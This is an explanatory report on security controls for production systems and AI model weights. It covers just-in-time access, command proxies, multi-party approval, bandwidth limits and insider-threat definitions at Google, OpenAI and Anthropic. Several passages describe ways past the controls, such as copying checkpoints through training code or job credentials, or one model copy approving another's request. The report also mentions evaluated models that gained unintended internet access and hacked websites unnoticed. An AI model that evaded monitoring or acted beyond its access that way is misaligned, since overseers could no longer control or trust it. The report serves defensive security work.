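*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) shows how such risks grow with the number of engineers. It assumes 14 engineers per service, each with a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. For one service, the chance of at least one major outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%. For 100 services with 1,400 engineers, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the same calculation works for the chance that someone steals at least one account.

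Google's alternative is access on demand, in which engineers can be eligible for a role without having its permissions. An engineer who needs the role requests temporary membership and explains why, and another authorized person must approve the request. The engineer then has the role's permissions for a limited time, typically less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the explanation must refer to an ongoing emergency.

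Software can check part of that explanation. Barrett and colleagues recommend including a reference that a program can look up, which would catch the invented ticket numbers that Teleport's sample rule lets through. For example, if a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the program can check that the ticket concerns that customer. An AI company could require the number of a training job and check in the scheduler whether that job has failed.

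The main benefit of Google's system is that engineers seldom need a grant. According to Google Cloud, grants for the services most critical to Google's security are so rare that a security team checks every one afterwards. They are rare because engineers can do most of their work through safe proxies. The time limit alone doesn't make Google's system stricter, since a grant lasts most of a day, compared with two hours in the AWS example.

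### How the Tool Proxy runs a command

A safe proxy checks an engineer's command against a policy and has it run on the engineer's behalf. The engineer receives only the result, whereas an access broker such as Teleport connects the engineer to the node.

Google describes one such proxy, the Tool Proxy, in a case study in the same book as Barrett and colleagues' chapter. Google's engineers do most administrative work with command-line tools, some of which can shut down a server. Adding logging and approval to every tool would have been difficult and expensive, so Google put both in a proxy that can run any of the tools. The case study's example policy covers Borg's command-line tool.

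| Line in the policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| `binary_in_mpm = 'borg'` | The proxy runs the Borg tool from a software package, in its latest version |
| `any_command = true` | The engineer may use the tool with any arguments |
| `allow = ['group:admin']` | Only members of the admin group may ask |
| `require_mpa_approval_from = ['group:admin-leads']` | A member of the leads group has to approve |
| `unit_tests` | A sample command with the expected answer, for testing the policy |

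Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job.

1. The engineer types the usual command, `borg kill`, with the proxy's name and address in front of it.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer is in the admin group.
3. The proxy waits until someone in the leads group approves.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends back its output.

Except in emergencies, the servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy. Without that rule, engineers could bypass the proxy, just as people who still have the old Session Manager permission can bypass AWS's approvals.

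This policy is simple but blunt, because even a harmless command that lists jobs would need a lead's approval. A more selective policy is possible. Google Cloud says, for example, that a proxy can allow commands that list resource use without approval but should require approval for commands that delete files. A proxy can also limit how often someone runs a command, which Czapiński and Wolafka recommend to prevent engineers from copying user data in bulk. On a training cluster, a limit on the amount of output would serve the same purpose for model weights, since a command that prints a file sends its contents to the engineer.

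An attacker could also take over the proxy. Google says this would not give the attacker high privileges, because the proxy passes on the engineer's identity and runs nothing under a role of its own. This protects the servers only if they can verify that identity themselves. In the Tool Proxy example, the servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy, so an intruder who controlled it might be able to run unapproved commands.

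### From ordinary SSH to approved commands

Google used to administer its machines over SSH. Once Borg could start and manage programs, most staff no longer needed to log in, but many kept their shell access. They used it for debugging, for teaching new engineers how the layers of the system fit together, and for disasters in which the higher-level tools might not work.

Google first brought SSH under central control with HIBA, which it released as open source in 2021. Google's *Announcing HIBA* (2021) explains that ordinary short-lived certificates can turn a person's access on or off everywhere, but don't specify which machines that person may use. HIBA adds this information to the certificates. Each server has a certificate that lists its properties, such as its owner and location. A user's certificate contains one or more grants, which list the properties a server must have. A small program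 on the server compares the two certificates at login. In Google's example, one grant gives access to all of a domain's servers in Seattle.

According to *HIBA*, Google's project page for the software, a server has to match every property in the grant, but properties that the grant leaves out don't matter. Forgetting to name the location would therefore open the servers in every city. HIBA avoids one weakness of Teleport's labels because the CA signs the server's properties. Someone with root on a training node can't relabel it as a development server without the CA's help, though they could switch off the check on that node.

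With HIBA in place, Google logged SSH logins both on the machine and at a central proxy, and sent the commands to software that looks for malicious behavior. Google Cloud acknowledges that such detection works only after the fact and that attackers can evade it. Google then took shells away from most staff and replaced them in different ways, depending on how predictable a team's work was:

- Teams that always ran the same few commands now call a narrow API, a function that does one defined task and returns a structured result. Google prefers this method because it is the safest and the easiest to audit.
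- Teams that can't foresee their commands use a safe proxy. A program on each machine runs any command it receives, but accepts commands only from a proxy that a security team operates.
- A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell for the hardest problems, after another person approves. Google logs a complete transcript of emergency SSH sessions.

Development teams also keep ordinary shell access to test machines, which run no production services.

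The controls have spread to more services in the past two years. In June 2024, Google Cloud wrote that "many other" services beyond the most critical ones used the strictest settings. The 2026 version says that "most production services" use them and that Google records exceptions in a risk register. Neither version gives the number of services.

The newer text also mentions that Google disables core dumps, which makes debugging harder. A core dump is a copy of a program's memory that the system saves when the program crashes. Engineers use core dumps to find out what went wrong, but the dumps can contain secrets such as root access keys. On a training node, they might also contain parts of the model.

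### What the approver can judge

A colleague may approve a role, a session or a single command, and they know much more about what they are approving when it is a single command.

| What the colleague approves | What they can see beforehand | What the engineer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a role | The engineer, the role and the reason | Anything the role permits until the grant ends |
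| A shell session | The engineer, the machine and the reason | Any command the account permits until the session ends |
| One command | The engineer, the reason and the exact command | Run that command |

Suppose an engineer asks for access because a training run has hung, and an intruder controls the engineer's laptop. An approver who sees only a request for a session has little evidence of the intrusion, because the engineer is real, the node is the right one and the run may have hung. If the intruder has to submit each command, the approver will see any command that copies a checkpoint directory to an unknown address, and can refuse it.

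Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, describe how their team at Google approved individual commands. (SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep services running.) An engineer sent a colleague the exact command and the reason for it. If the colleague agreed, the engineer could run that command once. Such an approval leaves an intruder almost nothing to reuse, whereas a four-hour grant would allow hundreds of commands.

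Command logs are also easier to check afterwards than session recordings. Barrett and colleagues note that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. The output of programs that redraw the whole screen makes sense only when someone replays the session, and one SSH connection can carry several sessions whose contents are mixed together.

However, the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. The sample command in the Tool Proxy policy, `file.borgcfg up`, starts a job from a configuration file, and an approver who sees only that line doesn't know what the file contains. Google addresses this with a separate control, Binary Authorization for Borg, which requires colleagues to review programs and job configurations before they run. Without such a control, an intruder could ask for approval to run a malicious script with a harmless-sounding name. Different colleagues might also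 approve several commands that are harmless individually but do damage together.

Approvers can also misjudge whether a command will help. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an AI assistant suggests restarting a program. The engineer judges the plan sound and approves it, but the restart doesn't help because the cause is a faulty configuration. This does no harm, since a restart is fairly safe. A changed learning rate in a training run would be harder to judge, so approvers of single commands, like Teleport's moderators, are a better defense against exfiltration than against subtle tampering.

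An engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues consider an approval system of little value if people can't say no. They suggest letting approvers report such requests to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

An attacker might also take over both the requester's and the approver's computers. Google considered giving staff a second, more secure computer for production work, but found this expensive and hard to maintain. Barrett and colleagues instead recommend showing very risky requests on the requester's phone and requiring the requester to confirm them there. This protects against an attacker who controls many of the company's workstations, but not against a malicious employee, who would confirm the request. Combining phone confirmation with a second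 person's approval largely protects against both threats.

### Access when nobody can approve

A system that requires approval for every repair can lock out the people who need to repair it. If a faulty update stops the approval service, for example, nobody can approve the command that would fix it.

For such lockouts, Google allows unilateral shell access, which lets one person log in without anyone else's approval. Google Cloud describes this as the only exception. Ordinary emergencies don't qualify, and for the most critical services even emergency access needs a second person. Google creates the SSH keys for lockouts in a separate process that auditors can check, and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It logs complete transcripts of the sessions that use them.

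Offline storage is important because an intruder could deliberately cause a lockout. If the emergency keys were on engineers' laptops, an intruder who controlled a laptop could disable the approval service and then log in without approval. With the keys offline, the intruder would also have to reach the hardware. Google Cloud does not say who can fetch the keys, whether they expire or how often anyone has used them. If they don't expire, they are a well-guarded form of standing access.

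The server must also be able to accept the login while other systems are down. HIBA allows this because the server needs to check only the two certificates, so Google recommends it for last-resort access.

Czapiński and Wolafka described looser fallbacks in 2019. If the approval service failed, an engineer could contact the team that ran it or ask to act alone, giving a written reason, which would probably alert the security team. If the proxy itself failed, the engineer could ask for temporary membership of the production group. If only the logging failed, the proxy could save its logs locally, where someone with root could edit them.

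Google's cloud customers can normally require its staff to ask them before viewing their data. During an outage, engineers can view the data without approval, according to a separate Google Cloud document, though Google logs the access.

People forget how to use emergency routes without practice, so Beekley and Bird's team used theirs periodically. Another team contacted them after every use to ask why. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the emergency route around Google's network checks work only from "panic rooms", which are places with extra physical security. An AI company could similarly keep its lockout keys in a safe that two people have to open together. This would restore the requirement for a second person without depending on any software.

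### The 13% estimate and the figures on misuse

Google estimated that Zero Touch Prod, the wider programme these controls belong to, could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The programme requires every change to production to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through a monitored emergency route.

According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google staff reached this number by setting criteria for which outages were relevant to the programme, applying them to a sample of postmortems (the reports that teams write after an outage), and then extending the result to all postmortems. The slides describe the result as 13% of the outages "in scope", so the share of all outages would be smaller if the criteria excluded many of them.

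The slides don't give the sample size. The estimate also depends on retrospective judgments about what would have happened, and it covers automation and rate limits as well as approvals. Most importantly, it concerns outages, many of which come from typing errors and other accidents. An attacker who can't use one route will look for another, so we can't use the estimate to infer what share of attacks the controls would stop.

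Beekley and Bird reported that after their team began enforcing the rules at the start of 2022, engineers used manual production access half as often as the year before. Fewer requests therefore reached human approvers, but the result doesn't show whether the remaining requests were safer. Both speakers stressed that they were describing their own teams, not all of Google.

There are some figures on misuse by Google's staff, but they don't measure these controls either. Motherboard's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse* reported that the company dismissed 18 people over security matters in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020. Misuse of systems, which can include viewing or changing user data against the rules, accounted for 13% of security allegations in 2019 (unrelated to the 13% in the outage estimate) and 10% in 2020. In 2020, 86% of allegations included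 mishandling confidential information, such as sending internal material to outsiders.

Motherboard did not report the total number of allegations, so we can't convert the percentages into numbers of cases. Dismissals doubled in two years, but this could reflect more staff or better detection as easily as more misuse. Google told Motherboard that most of the incidents involved corporate information. The figures end before a Google engineer stole confidential files about the company's AI systems. The number of malicious requests that approvers refused or missed would be more useful, but Google has not published it.

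### Debugging a new training run

Google's controls work best for services whose engineers run the same commands repeatedly. Even there, Beekley and Bird said that engineers often can't predict which changes they will need, during incidents or in ordinary project work. Outside Google, engineers at companies with strong security programs commonly need to work on production systems every day, according to the abstract of the conference talk *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*.

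A new training run is harder still. When it produces numbers that make no sense, a researcher may inspect one GPU, form a theory, test it on another and discard it, using commands that no one wrote down beforehand. Beekley and Bird said that an urgent approval takes about a minute. If the researcher needs 60 commands, the approvals interrupt a colleague 60 times and add an hour, during which 1,000 GPU servers may be doing nothing useful.

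A colleague who receives that many requests is likely to stop reading them. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE* that the growing volume of AI-written code tires code reviewers and leads to "rubber-stamping". Google's cloud customers have complained about a similar burden. Harrison (2025) explained in *Introducing audit-only mode for Access Transparency* that customers who had to approve access by Google's staff were spending time on requests for data that wasn't sensitive. Google responded with a mode that logs access and lets customers require approval only when they want it. This saves work, but the customer may learn of improper access only after it has happened.

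Google Cloud also accepts that its code-review rule can slow experiments. Some programs run without review, and Google puts those that are not otherwise contained on separate development machines, away from sensitive services. This works for experiments with public data. A frontier training run is harder to place because its code changes as often as an experiment's, while its weights are among the company's most valuable files. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names identity and access management among the protections against exfiltration and unauthorized modification of weights. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, Google raised its security standard for models with dangerous capabilities by adding measures against insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic also use approvals to protect model weights.

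AI agents could speed up the debugging, but they increase the number of requests. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that agents at Google must have identities separate from those of their developers and get access only on demand. One agent, AI Operator, diagnoses faults and proposes repairs. A person has to approve its critical operations, but it can fix minor incidents alone. Before a repair, other software simulates the effects and checks that the repair concerns an open incident. If the risk looks high, the software sends the request to a person. Engineers can also stop all agents at once. The agents choose from a list of existing tools, which makes their actions easier to check, but they may lack the right tool for a new kind of fault.

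An AI company could combine several of these methods. A proxy could run harmless commands without approval, such as those that show how busy each GPU is or where the training program has stopped. A colleague could approve any command that changes the run or reads a checkpoint. If the researcher still can't find the fault, the company could allow a short shell session with a moderator, as Teleport does. Approvers would then review only requests that could do serious harm, but someone would have to keep the list of harmless commands up to date.

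The company could also move much of the debugging away from the valuable weights. Researchers could have unrestricted access to a small cluster, just as Google leaves shells open on test machines, and try to reproduce the fault there with random weights. Some faults appear only on thousands of GPUs or after weeks of training, and for those researchers will still need access to the nodes that hold the real model.

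## OpenAI and Anthropic: approval for access to model weights

OpenAI and Anthropic both require another person to approve an employee's access to model weights, and that permission expires. They have published much less about their systems than Google has about its production services. Neither says how long a grant lasts or how many people may request one. It is also unclear whether their rules cover a shell on a training node, where the weights are already in memory and a thief doesn't need to open the storage.

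### AccessManager at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built to manage what its researchers and developers can access. OpenAI's research clusters run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes to schedule jobs. Employees sign in through Azure's identity service, which can require extra verification when a login looks risky. AccessManager then handles their requests for particular resources.

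Policies name the approvers for each resource and can be strict or flexible. The policy for storage that holds model weights is strict and requires multi-party approval. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the approvers also have to agree to a renewal. If employees could renew their own grants, a single approval might give them standing access to the weights, as long as they kept renewing.

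When an employee searches for a resource, AccessManager also uses a language model (GPT-4 in 2024) to suggest roles that would give access to it. OpenAI wants to steer people away from broad, generic roles. Someone who can't find the right narrow role will tend to request a broad one that a colleague mentioned, and a busy approver may grant it.

The model can't grant access itself. The employee checks the suggestion before requesting the role, and the approvers check it again if the policy requires their consent. A poor suggestion could still lead to excessive access if everyone assumes it is right. The search could also help an intruder using an employee's account find out which role gives access to the weights, though the intruder would still need the approvers' consent.

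OpenAI also protects the weights by connecting their storage to its environment over private links and blocking outgoing traffic from the research network except to approved destinations. It says that research sometimes needs exceptions to its security rules and that it balances these with other controls. It does not say how common the exceptions are.

In August 2026, after the July intrusions, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges". Some standing access had therefore remained two years after OpenAI described AccessManager. That access may have belonged to people or to programs, since OpenAI removed some vulnerable shared services at the same time. The company gave no figures for the privileges it removed or those that remain.

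### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic's published rules grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model needed these protections.

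Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection of more than 100 new security controls. One of them is two-party control, which works as follows:

1. An employee who needs access to model weights authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second party authorizes the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The permission times out automatically after a limited period.

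Approving access at the time of the request avoids a problem that Barrett and colleagues saw with approving group membership, where one decision can open a system for years. Anthropic says this approach also makes monitoring easier. If few people hold a grant at any moment, monitors have less legitimate access to watch, and a read of the weights by anyone else stands out.

The company does not say whether an open session, or a copy already in progress, stops when the grant ends. It lists session timeouts among its other access controls, but a session and a grant can end at different times, as they do on AWS.

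Two-party control was meant to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights. In an October 2024 plan, recorded in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) said it would remove such access and instead grant temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary. The plan also included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and decoy files that look like weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an attempt to open one is a strong sign of an intruder or a dishonest employee.

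In May 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. It didn't say whether any of the exceptions applied to two-party control, but even one that did could let someone skip the approval, as the old Session Manager permission does on AWS.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Weights are much larger than the code and logs that normally leave these environments, so a low limit makes stealing them slow and gives security systems time to detect the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems.

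In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic describes two-party authorization as a practice it took from other security-conscious organizations and the bandwidth limits as more specific to protecting weights. The limits complement authorization because they apply no matter who is logged in, including someone who should not have been approved. They can also remain effective against an intruder with root on a training node if equipment outside the node enforces them.

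OpenAI's approved list controls where data can go, and Anthropic's limit controls how much can leave in a given time. A thief might get around OpenAI's list by sending weights to an approved destination where they also have an account, such as a cloud storage service, or get around Anthropic's limit by finding a route that allows more data through. At least some legitimate routes must carry very large files, because Anthropic has to send its weights to the data centers that serve Claude to customers.

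Neither control offers much protection against tampering, because a malicious edit to a training script may be a few dozen characters long and enters the cluster rather than leaving it.

In 2025, Anthropic regarded the bandwidth limits as a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary. In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company was skeptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Until they are feasible, the bandwidth limits have to provide part of the protection that isolation would.

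### Weights in storage and weights in memory

A training program reads a checkpoint from storage when it starts and writes new ones as it runs. In between, the weights are in GPU memory. Someone with root on the training nodes could copy them from there without requesting access to the storage.

Stealing weights from the GPUs is harder than copying a file because large training runs usually divide the weights among many GPUs. One node may hold only a fragment, so a thief would have to collect the others and put them together. It is often easier to steal a checkpoint from storage. The training program needs permission to read and write checkpoints, and someone with root access to the node can usually use the program's credentials. The thief's requests would then look like the training job's routine access to its own files.

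A researcher may not need a shell to copy the weights. If they can change the training code, they can add a line that copies a checkpoint elsewhere. The job already has access to the weights, so the copy doesn't trigger an approval request. Anthropic's October 2024 plan addressed this by pairing multi-party authorization with mandatory code review for production code. OpenAI requires multi-party approval for code that its infrastructure teams deploy, but does not say that it reviews every experiment. It describes research workloads as diverse and rapidly changing.

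| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Storage that holds model weights | "Access to model weights" |
| Who approves | People named by the resource's policy | A second party, at the time of the request |
| How the grant ends | It expires unless renewed | It times out |
| Length of the grant | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outgoing traffic | Approved destinations only | Limited rate |
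| Approval for a shell on a training node | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's description clearly covers weights in storage. For running jobs, the company describes role-based permissions and limits on what a job's containers may do, but no second approver. Anthropic's phrase is broad enough to include weights in memory, and its definitions of insiders refer to "systems that process model weights", which would naturally include training nodes. But Anthropic has not said that opening a shell on such a node requires a second person's approval.

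An outsider can't tell from this whether either company has a gap, because both may well have stricter rules for training nodes than they publish. OpenAI says it withholds details of how it detects intrusions. Any company could test for such a gap by asking an engineer who can log in to a training node, but has no approval to read the weights, to try to obtain a checkpoint.

### Employees who could request access

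Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 security standard to protect model weights against most attackers. The version in force in May 2025 covered criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. It left out both state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

A footnote divided employees into "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders, and the standard required robust controls against only the basic ones. A basic insider was someone who "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider had persistent access to such systems or could request time-limited access.

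"Sophisticated" thus described a person's access, not their skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department would have been a basic insider, while a new engineer who could request an hour on a training node would have been a sophisticated one. The definition also counted people who had never made a request. If a company replaced the permanent accounts of 500 engineers with access on request, far fewer of them could reach the weights at any moment, but all 500 would remain outside the standard.

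Two-party control still applied to these people, because they were the ones who would use it. The footnote let Anthropic meet its standard without showing that the control would stop them.

The exclusion was new. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it eight days before activating ASL-3. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons:

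- The main danger from models at this level was that many people would get help with weapons from a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought they were more likely to manage this by tricking the public version of the model than by stealing the weights, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.
- The policy also had a threshold for models that could do AI research. The danger Anthropic associated with it was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

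Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. They also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the company still promised to stop, commonly get in by taking over an employee's account. If the company couldn't stop an employee covered by the exclusion, it was unclear how it could stop hackers using that employee's laptop.

This objection is strong but not decisive, because two-party control can work better against the gang than against the employee. An approver who phones the employee about a request from a hijacked account will discover that the employee didn't make it, whereas a dishonest employee would give a convincing reason for the request. A company can therefore reasonably claim some protection from hijacked accounts without claiming any from their owners. That claim depends on approvers making the call, and Anthropic has not described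 what its approvers check.

Critics also doubted that theft mattered so little. Someone who stole a model for commercial reasons might lose control of it or publish it, and anyone could then run it without safeguards. A rival developer could use stolen weights to speed up its own AI research, even if the model never sabotaged anything. Anthropic had written in the ASL-3 report that stolen weights would give malicious actors persistent access that it could not monitor. Anthropic's case for the exclusion is more convincing for weapons than for AI research, where one well-equipped thief could do a great deal with one copy.

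### Staff of the cloud companies

Anthropic's weights are also on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Claude in many data centers and whose staff can physically reach the machines. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this broke the policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team could probably extract the weights from a server. Habryka did not think that a cloud company's staff could count as Anthropic's "insiders".

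Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt one within a year at about 6%. The larger disagreement was about who the exclusion covered. Habryka had taken it to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if the cloud companies' staff were included.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the clouds. Another staff member, Holden, first wrote that the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. Holden later read the exclusion more narrowly, so that the standard did cover partners' employees who could touch the machines but were not authorized to use the weights,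 and believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

If Anthropic's own staff needed several messages to settle what the definition meant, the standard was a poor basis for an audit. Before testing anything, an auditor needs to know whether a technician in an Amazon data center counts as an outsider, a basic insider or an excluded insider. The exchange also shows that approval systems control only the requests made through them. Anthropic's two-party control doesn't cover a cloud technician who can physically reach the hardware without making a request to Anthropic. Anthropic requires equivalent controls from its partners, including approval for model deployments and protections against insiders, but people outside these companies can't check how well the controls work.

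### The policy since 2026

Anthropic's policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, no longer defines basic and sophisticated insiders. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". It reserves the right to change the details and says it will publish updates in its risk reports.

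The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are much stricter about insiders. Under the recommendations, once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Those employees include the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations alone, because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development.

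*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concluded that it was better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises that a company won't follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For access to weights, the rewrite removed a confusing exclusion without adding a clear promise about the people who had been excluded.

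The company's timetable is tight, because according to its roadmap, top-tier research could plausibly be automated from early 2027. The company aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and would use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by insiders, both human and AI. It aims to complete most of a broad program to harden its internal systems by July 2027.

### Access for AI agents

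AI agents now do much of the work that engineers once needed a shell to do. In a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks, and that its safeguards included monitoring and security controls. An agent that debugs a training run may need the same access as the engineer who started the run, and may keep that access overnight.

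OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about the credentials these agents hold. They don't explain whether an agent has its own identity or borrows its user's, whether its access expires when the task ends, or whether a person approves its requests to read weights. Google has said publicly that its agents must have separate identities and get access only on demand.

OpenAI's August 2026 changes focus on containing and monitoring the agents. Programs that run model-written code now need stronger sandboxes, which limit what the code can reach. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that taking over a single program or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A monitoring system also looks for unauthorized access and data theft, among other things.

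When the monitoring system finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could keep working for about an hour after the system detects a problem. That is a quick response for a human security team, but an agent can reach a whole cluster in minutes at the rate AWS allows. Short grants and narrow permissions are therefore even more useful for agents than for people, because they limit the damage before anyone reads the alert.

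Monitoring can also miss an agent entirely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Those resources may not have included model weights.

Agents also raise the question of whether the second party must be a person. Anthropic's October 2024 plan specified approval by an employee, but the company already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If one copy of a model requested access to the weights and another copy approved it, both might have the same flaw or follow the same malicious instruction. The approval would then add much less protection than a second person's.

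### RAND's levels and the EU Code of Practice

The usual outside yardstick for protecting weights is a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack opportunistically |
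| SL3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but differ on the risk from company employees, which is the point that matters most for access control. Reducing that risk is a key goal of SL3. The ASL-3 standard of May 2025 did not cover theft by any employee who could request access to systems that process weights, although these employees are the best placed to steal the weights. A company could therefore meet that standard and still fall short of SL3.

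In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. For the weapons models, Anthropic itself commits to protection at least as strong as ASL-3. At SL4, a time limit and one approver would be a small part of the defense, because a capable state could compromise both the requester and the approver, or attack the approval system itself.

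A second standard for comparison is the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its security measures, developers should authorize only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, require multi-factor authentication, and audit those permissions regularly. They should also limit how much data the tools that work with weights can output, and run background checks on people who could obtain access. When deciding which attackers to defend against, they should consider insiders.

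OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies, lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, encryption and detailed logging for unreleased weights. It also says that OpenAI restricts the interfaces through which staff work with weights to authorized users, regularly reviews their access, and applies rate limits and monitoring. To guard against insider threats, OpenAI screens and trains its staff and contractors and watches for unusual activity.

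The rate limits go beyond what OpenAI described in 2024, when it mentioned only restrictions on where traffic could go. They address the risk that an authorized person will take as much as possible during the few hours a grant lasts, which the grant's expiry does not prevent. But the framework describes each measure in a phrase or two and gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether moving a whole model out under the rate limit would take an afternoon or a year.

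### What outsiders have checked

Both companies have hired outsiders to assess their security. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a leading security consultancy had penetration-tested its research environment, but it did not name the firm or publish the results. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, which it did not describe.

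Both also hold standard certificates, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor checks that a company's controls operated as described over a period of months. The auditor might confirm, for example, that every request in a sample had a second approver. This is useful evidence that the control exists, but it doesn't show that the approvers would recognize a malicious request, or that an engineer couldn't reach the weights some other way.

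A 2026 failure at Anthropic gives some evidence of how long misuse can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained the problem within 90 minutes. By then, the access had been available for several weeks, and for about two weeks it had included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

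The incident shows that a person with a credential to run a powerful model can misuse it without approval to access its weights. The contractors took no weights, so the incident is not evidence that two-party control failed. The response to the tip was quick, but it could not prevent the contractors' access in the weeks before. A key that expired each day would have forced them to exploit the flaw repeatedly, which might have exposed them sooner.

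METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had the most relevant access of any outside organization. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, taking the company's security and monitoring safeguards into account. Some of the evidence was not public, so METR is better informed than other outsiders, but they cannot repeat its work.

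These reviews assess whether an AI system might cause harm on its own initiative, not who can log in to a training node, though the same weaknesses could help a human intruder. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from misaligned models as low, partly because the company thought the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. By his account, models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Once a second person has approved access, monitoring is the main way to notice if the holder misuses it.

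## Misuse by people who already had access: Google and ByteDance

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about 11 months copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Keyu Tian, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, interfered with a colleague's training jobs in 2024. Both already had accounts on their employers' systems, so neither had to steal a password or key. Someone approving access requests would have known them as colleagues with ordinary reasons to ask.

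### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run AI workloads efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the job authorized him to see confidential information about the hardware in Google's data centers, the software that manages it, and the models that run on it.

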